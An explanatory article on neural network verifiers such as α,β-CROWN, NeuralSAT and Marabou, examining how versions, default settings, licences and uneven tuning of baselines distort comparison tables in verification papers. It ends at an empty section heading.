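# Baseline configuration and tuning asymmetry in neural network verifier papers

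## What does a verifier paper compare, and what can be configured?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network meets a specification, or to find an input for which the network breaks it. Engineers want such proofs for networks that steer aircraft or classify images, because a tiny change to an input can flip a network's output and testing cannot cover every input. A paper that introduces a new verifier usually has a table comparing it with existing tools, which are called baselines.

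A current verifier can have about fifty adjustable settings. Authors know which settings of their own tool suit the test problems but often know much less about the settings of the baselines, so part of the reported gap between the tools may come from the settings rather than the new method.

### The verification problem

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formulation, which consists of a network N, a set of allowed inputs, and a condition on the output. The claim to prove is that N(x) meets the condition for every allowed x. Many tools instead check whether there is an allowed input that violates the condition, which is why some tables print "UNSAT" for a property that the tool proved and "SAT" for one that it refuted.

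The usual example of a specification is local robustness. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and requires the correct class to keep the highest score on every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small number ε. A common specification that doesn't involve images comes from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It requires that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not rate a strong left or a strong right turn as its worst option.

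A run ends when the verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample, or reaches the time limit undecided. Papers label the last case "unknown", "timeout" or "unproven". A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it can prove every true one, given enough time. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) explains that verification is NP-complete, so even a complete verifier often runs out of time on large networks. The time limit is therefore part of the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances.

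### One network, three configurations

Most verifiers prove properties by bound propagation. Starting from the allowed inputs, they compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values until they have limits on the output. The hard part is the nonlinear step, which in the simplest networks is the ReLU function. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Let x lie between -1 and 1, let

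y = 1.5 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x),

and let the task be to prove that y is greater than 0. The property is true. The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of x, so y never falls below 0.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, gives each neuron a range and ignores how the neurons depend on one another. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5. This bound is correct, but it allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which no x can cause. That makes it too loose to be useful, and the answer is "unknown".

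Linear bounds keep the dependence on x. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, gives the standard upper line. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l). Here that means ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(-x) ≤ (1 - x)/2. The x terms cancel when the two lines are added, leaving 1, so y is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

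The interval method can also prove the property if the tool splits the problem. On the half where x runs from 0 to 1, ReLU(-x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half. This method is called branch and bound. When the bounds on a problem do not settle it, the tool splits it into smaller problems and bounds each one, repeating this until every piece has a proof, some piece yields a counterexample, or time runs out.

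A configuration is the set of values chosen for all of a tool's adjustable settings. Here, one tool in three configurations gives two different table entries for the same network and property, although it is sound in all three.

The result can also depend on how much effort a tool spends on each bound. ReLU(z) also needs a line underneath it, and the tool can choose any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. Take w = ReLU(x) - 0.5x + 0.1 on the same range of x. The lower bound on w is -0.4 with either α = 1 or α = 0. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves that w is positive. A tool can search for this slope by gradient steps. If it starts from α = 1 and moves by 0.1 a step, it needs five steps, so it returns "unknown" with a limit of three steps and finds a proof with a limit of ten.

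### The settings of current tools

α,β-CROWN, which took first place in VNN-COMP 2026, the annual competition of such tools, has all these choices and many more. The first column of figures below comes from MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for a MATLAB interface to the tool. The second comes from MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, which reproduces the file of settings that the tool's developers published for ACAS Xu.

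| Setting | What it controls | Default in the MATLAB interface | Developers' values for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding method | How tight and how costly each bound is | Depends on the chosen algorithm | CROWN (linear bounds, slopes not optimised) |
| Optimisation steps before splitting | How long the tool improves the slopes | 100 | 10 |
| Optimisation steps during splitting | The same, for each batch of pieces | 50 | 10 |
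| Object of splitting | Whether to cut the input range or a neuron's range | Neurons | Inputs |
| Branching rule | Which input or neuron to cut next | "kfsb", which tests a few candidates | "naive", which cuts the widest input |
| Batch size | How many pieces the tool bounds at once | 64 | 1,000 |
| Counterexample search | When it runs, and from how many random starts | Before, 64 starts | After, 10,000 starts |

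The developers' file sets 17 options, and the reasoning behind them can be inferred from the size of the input. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so halving each of them once gives 32 boxes. A graphics processor can bound thousands of boxes at a time, which makes it efficient to compute quick bounds on very many boxes. Halving every input of a 28 by 28 pixel image once would give 2^784 boxes. For such an image, the tool does better to split neurons, treating a ReLU first as active and then as inactive, and to spend more steps on each bound. A user who applied the ACAS Xu file to an image classifier would probably get poor results, even from a strong tool.

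The branching rule has a large effect on how many bounds the tool needs, though none on whether any single bound is correct. Suppose the current lower bound on the output is 10a + 0.1b, where the input a spans a range of width 1 and the input b a range of width 2. The naive rule splits b because its range is wider. Smart branching, as Li and colleagues call it, multiplies each width by the size of the coefficient, gets 10 for a and 0.2 for b, and splits a, which can improve the bound far more. They usually prefer smart branching but add that it does not always help.

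Batch size affects a verifier's speed and memory use. Under a time limit, it also affects which instances the verifier decides, because a tool that bounds pieces too slowly leaves some undecided.

Other tools rest on a different kind of search and have different settings. Verifiers such as MIPVerify and Venus translate the whole question into a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may take only whole values, and pass it to a general solver. Each ReLU gets a binary variable d, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output r has to satisfy

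r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·d, r ≤ z - l·(1 - d).

With d = 1 these constraints force r = z, and with d = 0 they force r = 0. The solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the constraints to the same upper line as before. It therefore solves the small example above without branching if it has the true range of -1 to 1 for each ReLU's input. If a less precise earlier step had supplied the range -3 to 3, which is still correct, the first bound on y would be -1.5 and the solver would have to branch. The method a tool uses to compute l and u before it builds the program is thus a setting that can affect whether the solver has to branch, and the solver has many parameters of its own.

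Other kinds of verifier can also call an external solver. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN combines its bounds with mixed integer programming on smaller networks and needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on certain benchmarks. Its bounding library, auto_LiRPA, offers mixed integer programming as well as interval bounds, several kinds of linear bounds, and cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten a bound. Someone who runs α,β-CROWN without the licence may have to leave out one of its methods, but the results table will still list the tool as α,β-CROWN.

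Marabou belongs to a third family, which treats verification as checking whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a system description, describes Marabou's first version as having its own linear programming engine and only limited means of reasoning about the network as a whole. A tool built this way may have no counterpart to a setting such as the number of slope optimisation steps, which is one reason that giving every tool the same values cannot make a comparison fair.

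Numerical precision can also be configured. Verification theory uses real numbers, but computers round them. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit arithmetic, which is faster on most graphics processors, or in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more exact. Rounding matters most when an output lies almost on the boundary of the condition, because a tool may then report a counterexample that disappears when another program evaluates the same network on the same input. The organisers of the 2026 competition made a separate class for counterexamples that satisfy the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

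### Versions, defaults and author configurations

Two facts have to be known before a row in a table means anything: which program the authors ran, and with which settings.

The version is the exact release or state of the code. It can matter as much as any setting, and developers compare their new versions with old ones. For example, *Marabou 2.0* includes runtime comparisons against an early Marabou. α,β-CROWN currently has two public code bases, a main version and a copy of its competition entry, and the developers ask people to use the copy only for reproducing competition results. Readers can't tell from "We compared with α,β-CROWN" which one was used.

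The default configuration is what a tool uses when the user changes nothing. A tool can have several layers of software, each with its own defaults. For example, the default learning rate for the slopes α (the size of each optimisation step) is 0.5 in auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* and 0.1 in the MATLAB interface. A paper that reports "default settings" should therefore also name the layer.

An author configuration is the set of values that a tool's own developers chose or published for a given benchmark, such as the ACAS Xu file above. Developers often make these easy to find. The code page for *β-CROWN*, one of the methods the tool is named after, points users to a single configuration file that holds all parameters. Copying the file may still not be enough. The ACAS Xu settings are meant for the competition's versions of those networks, so MathWorks had to rescale the first and last layers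 and the inputs before using the settings with its own copies. The outputs of its copies also had the opposite sign, so it had to change one option from "max" to "min". Missing either step would have meant running the developers' settings on a problem they were not made for.

Tuning is the search for good settings, and the tuning budget is the number of configurations tried or the computing time used. People usually tune by hand, but in automated algorithm configuration a program does the search. König defines this formally. For a tool with a set Θ of possible configurations and a set Π of instances, let c(θ, π) be a measure to be minimized, such as the running time of configuration θ on instance π. The program searches for the θ that minimizes the sum of c(θ, π) over all π in Π, and stops when the budget runs out. The training instances used for this search should be separate from those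 in the final comparison, because settings will look better on the instances they were tuned on than on others.

Tuning asymmetry occurs when researchers spend more effort finding good settings for one tool in a comparison than for the others. In König's notation, the new tool's row shows its performance near the best θ that its developers could find, while the baseline's row shows its performance at its starting θ. The difference between the rows is the sum of a difference in method and a difference in search, which can't be separated using the table alone. This asymmetry can arise without bad faith. Brix and colleagues say that fair comparison is difficult partly because authors may spend extra time tuning their own method.

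### What a results table contains

A typical table has one row for each verifier and one or more columns for each benchmark. The entries are counts of instances by outcome, often with an average running time. For image classifiers, many authors instead report verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

The small network from earlier can supply a complete benchmark. Setting the constant, originally 1.5, to 0.8, 1.5 and 2.5 gives three instances. The property is false for 0.8, since x = 1 gives y = -0.2, and true for the other two values.

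| Configuration of the same tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, no splitting, counterexample search on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, no splitting, counterexample search on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interval bounds, one split at x = 0, counterexample search on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear bounds, no splitting, counterexample search off | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A paper would include only one of these four rows, under the tool's name. MathWorks' own demonstration shows the same thing at a more realistic size. With branch and bound switched off, it checks 20 images of handwritten digits and gets 4 proofs, 13 counterexamples and 3 unproven cases. The three unproven images may well be robust, but in this configuration the tool never does the splitting that might have settled them.

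Average times can also mislead, depending on how a paper treats timeouts. The Python interface of α,β-CROWN stops after 360 seconds unless the user sets another limit. If two instances take 2 seconds each and a third reaches that limit undecided, the average is about 121 seconds when the third counts as 360 seconds and 2 seconds when it is left out. If a change of settings decides the third instance in 10 seconds, both averages become about 4.7 seconds, so the better configuration looks slower in a table that averages only solved instances.

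Some papers use the same kind of table to compare training methods. Certified training builds the verifier's bounds into the training objective to make a network's properties easier to prove, and papers on it compare methods by the verified accuracy of the resulting networks. A baseline in these papers is an older training method, with settings such as learning rates and the size of ε during training. A reader can ask about both these settings and those of the verifier used to measure accuracy.

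## How does a baseline end up with worse settings than the new tool?

Authors get a baseline's results either by copying numbers from an earlier publication or by running another team's tool themselves, which involves installing it, choosing its settings and sometimes converting the networks. Any of these steps can lower the baseline's result.

### Old versions and default settings

Verifiers improve quickly, so a year-old baseline can be much weaker than the current tool. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer compared the version of their verifier that entered VNN-COMP 2024 with a later version on the same benchmarks. The older version solved 84.7% of the instances and the later one 88.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of image classifiers, the share rose from 72.5% to 91.0%, mainly because the developers had found a way to use less memory on networks with many outputs.

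Old code can also contain bugs that the developers have since fixed. NeuralSAT's developers write on its code page that the version they entered in 2023 had errors that produced unsound results.

Even careful authors can pick up the wrong version of a baseline. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) give the same commit, the identifier for an exact version of the code, for NeuralSAT, although the 2024 entry describes search strategies that the team had added since 2023. Both entries also list the same ten benchmarks. They omit SafeNLP, a set of text classifiers, yet NeuralSAT solved 977 SafeNLP instances in 2024, according to the competition figures in *Out of the Shadows* (2025), a paper on the verifier CORA. Someone probably copied part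 of the 2024 entry from the 2023 one, so anyone who downloaded that commit to run the 2024 version may have got the 2023 version. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives a different commit.

Default settings hurt some tools more than others. Duong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN once with its developers' competition configuration files, which change ten settings on average, and once without them. It solved 88.8% of the instances with the files and 71.9% without. On ACAS Xu, it solved all 186 instances with the files and 113 without, probably because the developers' file splits inputs on this benchmark while the default splits neurons.

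NeuralSAT makes that choice itself, based on the size of the input. A seemingly even-handed comparison with "default settings for all tools" therefore favours tools that configure themselves, because the developers of the others expected users to supply a configuration file.

König deliberately ran eight verifiers with their default settings to learn what a practitioner would get from them out of the box. That design suits his question, but not a comparison meant to show that a new algorithm is better, because the defaults then handicap the baseline for reasons unrelated to its algorithm.

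### Missing licences, wrong switches and faulty conversions

Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Three use Gurobi (optional for one), two need MATLAB, and PyRAT has a closed-source licence from its developer, the French research agency CEA. The competition rules require each team to supply scripts that obtain any licence its tool needs. Researchers who run the same tools for their own papers have to get the licences themselves.

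Without the licence, the program may stop with an error, which the authors will notice, or it may skip a step and return "unknown" more often, which makes the method look weak. NeuralSAT, for example, could skip its attempt to solve small networks directly as a mixed integer program, a step that Duong and colleagues credit with a rise from 94.3% to 98.1% on SafeNLP. Clear published cases of a missing licence are hard to find, as expected, because results tables don't show the fault.

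A baseline can lose credit for correct answers because of one wrong setting. König notes that some verifiers do not return counterexamples by default. Since 2022, the competition has penalized a claimed violation as an error if the tool supplies no valid counterexample. Papers that reuse its scoring scripts apply the same rule. Developers also make such mistakes with their own tools. In 2024, many penalties came from counterexamples in the wrong format. *Out of the Shadows* takes its baselines from the ranking made after those problems were fixed.

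Converting the problem can also cause trouble. Specifications are written in a file format called VNN-LIB, and Ladner and colleagues report that its first version had no well-defined syntax and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own, and these programs accepted slightly different files. A second version with a formal grammar appeared only in 2026.

A conversion can be correct and still slow the baseline down. Some verifiers cannot handle max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. Brix and colleagues point out that a program called DNNV can rewrite such a layer with ReLUs. The rewriting rests on the identity

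max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a).

Rewriting max pooling with ReLUs takes three ReLUs for each window of four values. A 28 by 28 image has 196 windows of 2 by 2 pixels, so pooling it once adds 588 ReLUs, each of which the verifier may have to split. If the new tool reads the original network and the baseline reads the rewritten one, they solve problems of different sizes.

An incorrect conversion is worse, because the baseline then analyzes a different network. Running each counterexample on the original network is a sensible check, but it catches only false violations, not false proofs.

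### Reimplementations and copied numbers

Authors who find the original tool too hard to install may use someone else's implementation of its method. A natural candidate is NeuralVerification.jl, a library of verification algorithms in the programming language Julia. Brix and colleagues record that it came tenth of 12 in the 2021 competition, but this is weak evidence of how good the algorithms are, since the ranking favours tools that support every benchmark. It is unclear whether any paper has used the library in place of an original tool.

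Duong and colleagues concluded from their competitions that engineering matters perhaps as much as the new ideas in a paper. Their examples include a quick search for counterexamples before attempting a proof, and rules that pick a method to suit the network. Someone who rebuilds a method from its published description gets the idea but misses most of this engineering.

Copied numbers were produced with an old version of the tool, on another machine and under another time limit. SafeNLP illustrates how much this can matter. In the 2024 competition figures that *Out of the Shadows* reproduces, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances and NeuralSAT solved 977. Duong and colleagues ran the 2024 competition code of both tools on their own machine, with 500 seconds for each instance, and got 1,059 and 1,018, which narrowed the gap from 103 instances to 41.

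Percentages are riskier to copy than counts. On a benchmark that shares its name with the verifier CORA, both papers credit α,β-CROWN with 24 proofs and 134 counterexamples. *Out of the Shadows* reports this as 87.8%, which implies 180 instances, while Duong and colleagues report it as 43.9%, which implies 360. Comparing one tool's percentage from the first paper with another tool's from the second would therefore make the first tool look twice as good as it is relative to the other.

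### Tuning on the reported instances

Authors can also choose their own tool's settings on the same instances they report results on. In 2021, the competition's organisers tried to prevent this by encouraging teams that proposed a benchmark to supply a script for generating new random instances, and in 2022 they made randomisation mandatory. Papers written after the competition usually lack this protection, because the final instances are public by then.

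This kind of tuning can happen without a settings file. NeuralSAT has no benchmark-specific settings, but its developers added two techniques after the 2024 competition. These helped most on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SafeNLP, where the older version had trailed α,β-CROWN by the widest margins. The developers then reported the improved score on the same benchmarks. In *Out of the Shadows*, a new rule for choosing what to split beat an older one by 1.8 percentage points on SafeNLP, and the main table gives the winning variant's results on the same instances. This is normal development work, but some of the gain may not carry over to instances the developers had never seen.

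### Why no bad faith is needed

Authors know their own tool best. Brix and colleagues observe that many of the most successful verifiers combine several strategies, each with its own settings, and that choosing well among them is hard without in-depth knowledge of the tool. When the VNN-COMP organisers ran every tool themselves in 2021, they had to work with the developers to debug many of the installations. Researchers rarely have that kind of help with all of their baselines.

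Researchers also react differently to a bad result from a baseline than to one from their own tool. If their tool fails on an instance it should solve, they look for the cause and often find a bug or a poor setting. When a baseline fails on the same instance, they are less likely to investigate, because they didn't particularly expect it to succeed and the failure fits the paper's claim. The baseline's problems can therefore stay in the results table without anyone intending to treat it unfairly.

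Publication incentives also favor tuning the new tool over the baseline. Reviewers want to see an improvement over earlier work, and tuning the new tool can improve the paper's main result, while tuning the baseline can only reduce the new tool's lead. Tuning also takes a lot of computing time. König needed about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time to run eight verifiers on 79 networks, with one configuration for each verifier. Testing twenty configurations of each would have taken roughly twenty times as much.

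### One try against twenty

Tuning alone can give a new verifier a sizable lead. Suppose that two verifiers are equally strong, and that a randomly chosen configuration of either one solves 50 of 100 instances on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that the counts are independent and normally distributed. If the new verifier is run with 20 random configurations and only the best result is reported, that result will average about 59 instances. The baseline, run once with a random configuration, will average 50.

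Suppose two equally good tools each solve 50 instances on average, with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of 5. The new tool is run 20 times and its best result is reported, while the baseline is run once. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87 on average, so the new tool's best run solves about 50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59 instances, while the baseline solves about 50. The table then shows a lead of about nine instances, even though the tools are equal. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the baseline comes out ahead in only one of 21 comparisons on average.

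If the baseline also gets twenty tries, its expected best rises to 59, which closes the gap on average. In any one comparison, the two best runs will still differ by about three instances. Five tries would raise the baseline's expected best to about 56, which removes more than half of the false lead.

Whether the lead holds on 100 new instances of the same kind depends on where the spread comes from. Suppose first that the configurations really differ in strength, for example because some split inputs and others split neurons. The chosen configuration is then a good one and solves about 59 of the new instances, while the baseline's only configuration again solves about 50. A user choosing between these two configurations would be right to take the new tool. But the lead still isn't evidence that its method is better, because trying 20 configurations of the baseline would have found an equally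 good one.

If all configurations are equally strong, but each happens to suit some of the 100 instances better than others, then the configuration with the highest count is just the luckiest one. On new instances it solves about 50, and its lead disappears.

The size of the spread does not distinguish the two cases, because if every instance were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation would also be √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, the value assumed here. Most real comparisons probably lie between the two. If half of the variance came from real differences, the chosen configuration would solve about 55 of the new instances.

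Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) state in the conference checklist for *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that verification results are deterministic and so need no error bars. A repeated run on the same instance will usually give the same answer, but chance still affects the results in the example because the benchmark could have contained a different 100 instances.

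In practice, developers build on configurations that have worked, so they may gain more from 20 tries than the calculation in the example suggests. But similar configurations tend to solve the same instances, so 20 tries are equivalent to fewer than 20 independent ones. Developers also usually choose default settings with care, so a baseline run with its defaults may do better than one with a randomly drawn configuration, except on networks that the defaults don't suit.

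### What four recent papers report

König complains that it is often unclear how authors chose their baselines, and that authors therefore claim state-of-the-art performance for several methods that no one has compared directly. He adds that authors have often created benchmarks only to evaluate their own method.

Four papers from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of current practice. The NeuralSAT paper, *Out of the Shadows* and the paper by Zhou and colleagues have already come up. Zhou and colleagues introduce BICCOS, which turns branches α,β-CROWN has already proved into extra constraints for the remaining ones. The fourth paper, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), presents a method that fixes each undecided ReLU first as active and then as inactive, records what this forces on the other ReLUs, and uses these facts to rule out branches later. The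 four papers are a small, hand-picked sample, and all come from people who develop competition tools, so they don't establish how common any practice is.

| Paper | Baselines | Version stated? | Source of the baselines' settings | Tuning of the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two earlier methods in α,β-CROWN, rerun; six other tools, copied | Rerun: code base linked, no commit in the settings appendix. Copied: competition year | Rerun: developers' competition settings on competition benchmarks, listed values on the others. Copied: each tool's own team | Same settings plus new ones for the added method; the appendix does not say how the authors chose these |
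| Duong and colleagues | α,β-CROWN and an older NeuralSAT, rerun | Yes, with a commit for α,β-CROWN | Developers' competition settings, and separately the defaults | No settings per benchmark; two techniques added after the 2024 competition and reported on its benchmarks |
| *Out of the Shadows* | Five tools, copied | Competition year (2024, after fixes) | Each tool's own team | Fixed iteration limits; design variants compared on reported benchmarks |
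| Davis and Wu | Marabou and α,β-CROWN, rerun | "Most recent versions", no number | Not given in the main text | Fixed limits on the new step; the main text does not say how the authors chose them |

Zhou and colleagues ran their method and the two earlier ones in the same toolbox, on the same machine and with the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, so the comparison is informative about the added constraints. On the four competition benchmarks in their main table, BICCOS proved between one and six more instances than the better of the two earlier methods, for example 140 against 135 on Tiny ImageNet. Its lead over the tools with copied numbers is far larger. On Tiny ImageNet, the copied figure for PyRAT is 48. Zhou and colleagues note that the copied results come from different hardware. Their own graphics card had 96 GB of memory, while the largest in the 2024 competition had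 24 GB. PyRAT may well be the weaker tool on this benchmark, but the gap of 92 instances can't be attributed to the method alone.

Duong and colleagues give the most complete account of a baseline. They name the exact commit of α,β-CROWN, run it with both its developers' settings and its defaults, and print both results. NeuralSAT leads by about 17 percentage points against the defaults but trails by three instances, 2,277 to 2,280, against the developers' settings. They also tried several time limits and chose 500 seconds because the scores then resembled those of the competition.

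In *Out of the Shadows*, the new tool, CORA, is at a disadvantage. The five baselines have settings from their own developers and results from competition servers. The paper runs CORA on a laptop whose graphics card has 8 GB of memory, a weaker machine chosen to avoid objections that the comparison was unfair. CORA still matched the best result on four of the eight benchmarks. Those eight do not include CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, where memory caused trouble for the 2024 version of NeuralSAT, so the paper does not show how CORA would do on such networks.

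Davis and Wu built their method into both baselines and compared each tool with and without it on the same machine. The gains were large with Marabou, which went from 102 proofs to 137 on handwritten-digit classifiers. α,β-CROWN, which already included BICCOS, gained only one, two, two and four proofs on four benchmarks of 200 instances each.

The last of these benchmarks is Tiny ImageNet, where α,β-CROWN proved 131 instances without the new method and 135 with it. On a benchmark of that name, Zhou and colleagues report 140 for BICCOS, and Duong and colleagues got the same number from α,β-CROWN with its developers' settings. The instances appear to be the same, since Davis and Wu, like Duong and colleagues, have 200 of them and found 43 counterexamples. The baseline in the newest paper is therefore nine proofs below what others got from the same tool, while the new method adds four.

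Something similar happened on a CIFAR network called CNN-B-Adv. Davis and Wu's baseline proved 95 of 200 instances (47.5%) with 350 seconds for each. Zhou and colleagues report 54.5% with 200 seconds, using a variant of BICCOS that explores several search trees at once. If both papers used the same images, Davis and Wu's baseline proved fewer instances despite having more time. Zhou and colleagues' newer graphics card may explain part of the gap, and Davis and Wu may have run BICCOS without the multi-tree search. Without the baseline's settings, readers can't tell whether the four extra proofs on Tiny ImageNet would remain if the baseline started from 140.

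## How much can settings change a verifier's result?

Several groups have measured the effect of settings with automated algorithm configuration, in which a search program chooses a tool's settings. Their results range from no significant gain to a tenfold cut in computing time. Much of that variation comes from what they compared the tuned tool with, and from whether they measured computing time or the number of instances solved.

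### How a search program chooses settings

Someone first has to choose the parameter space, meaning which settings the program may change and which values it may try. This space can be tiny or infinite. In *Cubing for Tuning*, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2025) let a program vary two settings of Marabou, one with four possible values and one with three, which gives 12 configurations. König let a program vary 62 parameters of the solver Gurobi, some of which can take any value in a continuous range.

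The program also needs training instances, which should resemble the problems the tool will face later, and a measure to minimize. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) distinguishes searches that minimize running time from those that improve solution quality. Both running time and undecided instances matter in verification papers, so König used PAR10 (penalized average running time), which counts each undecided instance as ten times the time limit.

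Suppose the limit is 100 seconds and there are three training instances:

| Configuration | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | PAR10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 10 | timeout | 340 |
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 1 | 1 | timeout | 334 |
| C | timeout | timeout | 5 | 668 |
| B and C side by side | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 |

A program choosing a single configuration would pick A, although A is six times slower than the default on two of the three instances. It would reject C, which is the worst of the four on its own. But a parallel portfolio of B and C, which runs both at the same time and stops when either finishes, beats everything else in the table. The portfolio uses two processor cores, and its CPU time, summed over both, averages 4.7 seconds.

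Trying every configuration on every instance would take far too long. SMAC, the search program that König used, runs a few configurations and fits a statistical model that predicts how well the others would perform. It then runs the most promising ones, updates the model and repeats these steps until it reaches its time limit.

The search should change several settings together, because their effects can depend on one another. Wu and colleagues give an example from Kissat, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. On one hard formula, switching off the "tumble" setting cut the running time by about 15%, and switching off "bump" made the run more than five times slower, but switching off both cut the running time by more than 40%. Someone testing one setting at a time would have left "bump" on and missed this combination.

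The last step, testing on separate instances, guards against settings that merely suit the training set. Schröder, Baratchi and colleagues discuss the same problem in machine learning in an abstract for COSEAL (2026), a workshop on choosing and configuring algorithms. They call it overtuning when a search keeps improving its validation score while performance on new data gets worse. Their preliminary results suggest that countermeasures work best when data are scarce. Many verification benchmarks have 200 instances or fewer, so overtuning probably matters for verifiers too.

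Wu and colleagues deliberately induced overtuning in Kissat by tuning it on a single small piece of a formula. In two of ten runs, the tuning produced a strategy that worked poorly on the rest of the formula. A check on separate pieces rejected the strategy both times. Without the check, Kissat became much slower in those two runs.

### Tuned solver settings in MIPVerify and Venus

In the early 2020s, König, Jan van Rijn and Holger Hoos tuned Gurobi inside two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, whose developers had left it at its default settings.

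The benchmarks were two handwritten-digit classifiers, SDPdMLPA and mnistnet, and the ACAS Xu networks. For each classifier, the search used 184 instances, half for training and half for validation, and reserved the other 9,816 images for testing. For ACAS Xu, it used 20 instances and left 152 for testing. Each search had four rounds of two 24-hour SMAC runs, so tuning a tool took 192 hours of search plus the time for validation.

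König found no single configuration that significantly improved average CPU time over Gurobi's default, because the instances differed too much from one another. One configuration could solve an instance 500 times faster than the default but time out on another that the default solved.

The small search budget may also have contributed. A timeout in the final tests took up to 38,400 seconds on one core. If the search used the same limit, a 24-hour run had time for only two timeouts of that length.

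König therefore built portfolios with Hydra, a method that adds one configuration per round and scores each candidate only by how much it improves the existing portfolio. In the table above, C would get credit for instance 3, and its failures on the other two instances would not count against it because B already covers them. Each portfolio could contain up to four configurations.

| Verifier and network | Comparison configuration | Reduction in average CPU time | Undecided before and after |
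|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | Gurobi defaults, 32 cores | 4.7 times | 21.29% → 14.96% |
| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | Gurobi defaults, 4 cores | 2.6 times | 17.74% → 14.96% |
| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | Gurobi defaults, 1 core | 2.4 times | 17.66% → 14.96% |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | Gurobi defaults, 1 core | 1.6 times | 1.57% → 1.38% |
| Venus, SDPdMLPA | Venus and Gurobi defaults | 10.3 times | 9.76% → 6.10% |
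| Venus, mnistnet | Venus developers' settings, Gurobi defaults | 7.3 times | 1.63% → 0.58% |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | Venus developers' settings, Gurobi defaults | 3.0 times | 1.75% → 1.17% |

The averages are PAR10 scores over the instances that at least one approach solved.

The factor of 4.7 for MIPVerify compares the portfolio with Gurobi on 32 cores, which is how MIPVerify's developers had used it. Gurobi uses all available cores by default, and the extra cores apparently helped little here. Limiting it to one core, with the same CPU time budget, halved the average CPU time. The 4.7 is therefore roughly a factor of two from the core count multiplied by a factor of 2.4 from the portfolio.

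This result depends on counting CPU time, which König chose because it reflects how much computation is used. A user who cares about waiting time could see the result differently. If all cores were busy throughout, 39,772 CPU seconds on 32 cores would take about 1,240 seconds, while the portfolio's 8,478 CPU seconds on four cores would take about 2,120. However, that user could run eight of these four-core portfolios at once on the 32-core machine.

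The penalty for timeouts also has a large effect on the averages. The 32-core default timed out on 694 instances that the portfolio solved. Each counts as 384,000 seconds, so they contribute roughly 31,000 seconds of the default's 39,772-second average. The factor of 4.7 therefore comes mostly from the portfolio solving more instances within the limit, and doesn't mean that a typical instance ran 4.7 times faster.

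The largest gain, 10.3 for Venus, was measured against the weakest baseline. Venus's developers had published no settings for SDPdMLPA, so König ran all of Venus with its defaults. On the two benchmarks with published settings, the gains were 7.3 and 3.0. On all three benchmarks, the portfolio also switched off the extra constraints that Venus normally adds and let Gurobi generate its own, so that the search could tune Gurobi's settings for them. Some of the gain may come from this switch, and the results don't separate its effect from that of the tuned parameters.

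The portfolio probably accounts for nearly all of the gain that remains after these adjustments, since single configurations brought no significant improvement. The exact share can't be calculated because the tables have no row for the best single configuration.

The held-out test also has a small flaw, because the reported results include the instances used for tuning. The timeouts for the digit classifiers are shares of all 10,000 images, including the 184 tuning images. For example, the MIPVerify portfolio left 1,496 SDPdMLPA instances undecided, which is exactly 14.96% of 10,000. The plots for ACAS Xu also cover all 172 instances. This can hardly affect the digit results, where less than 2% of the instances were used for tuning, but it matters more for ACAS Xu, where 12% were.

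### Tuning on the instance itself

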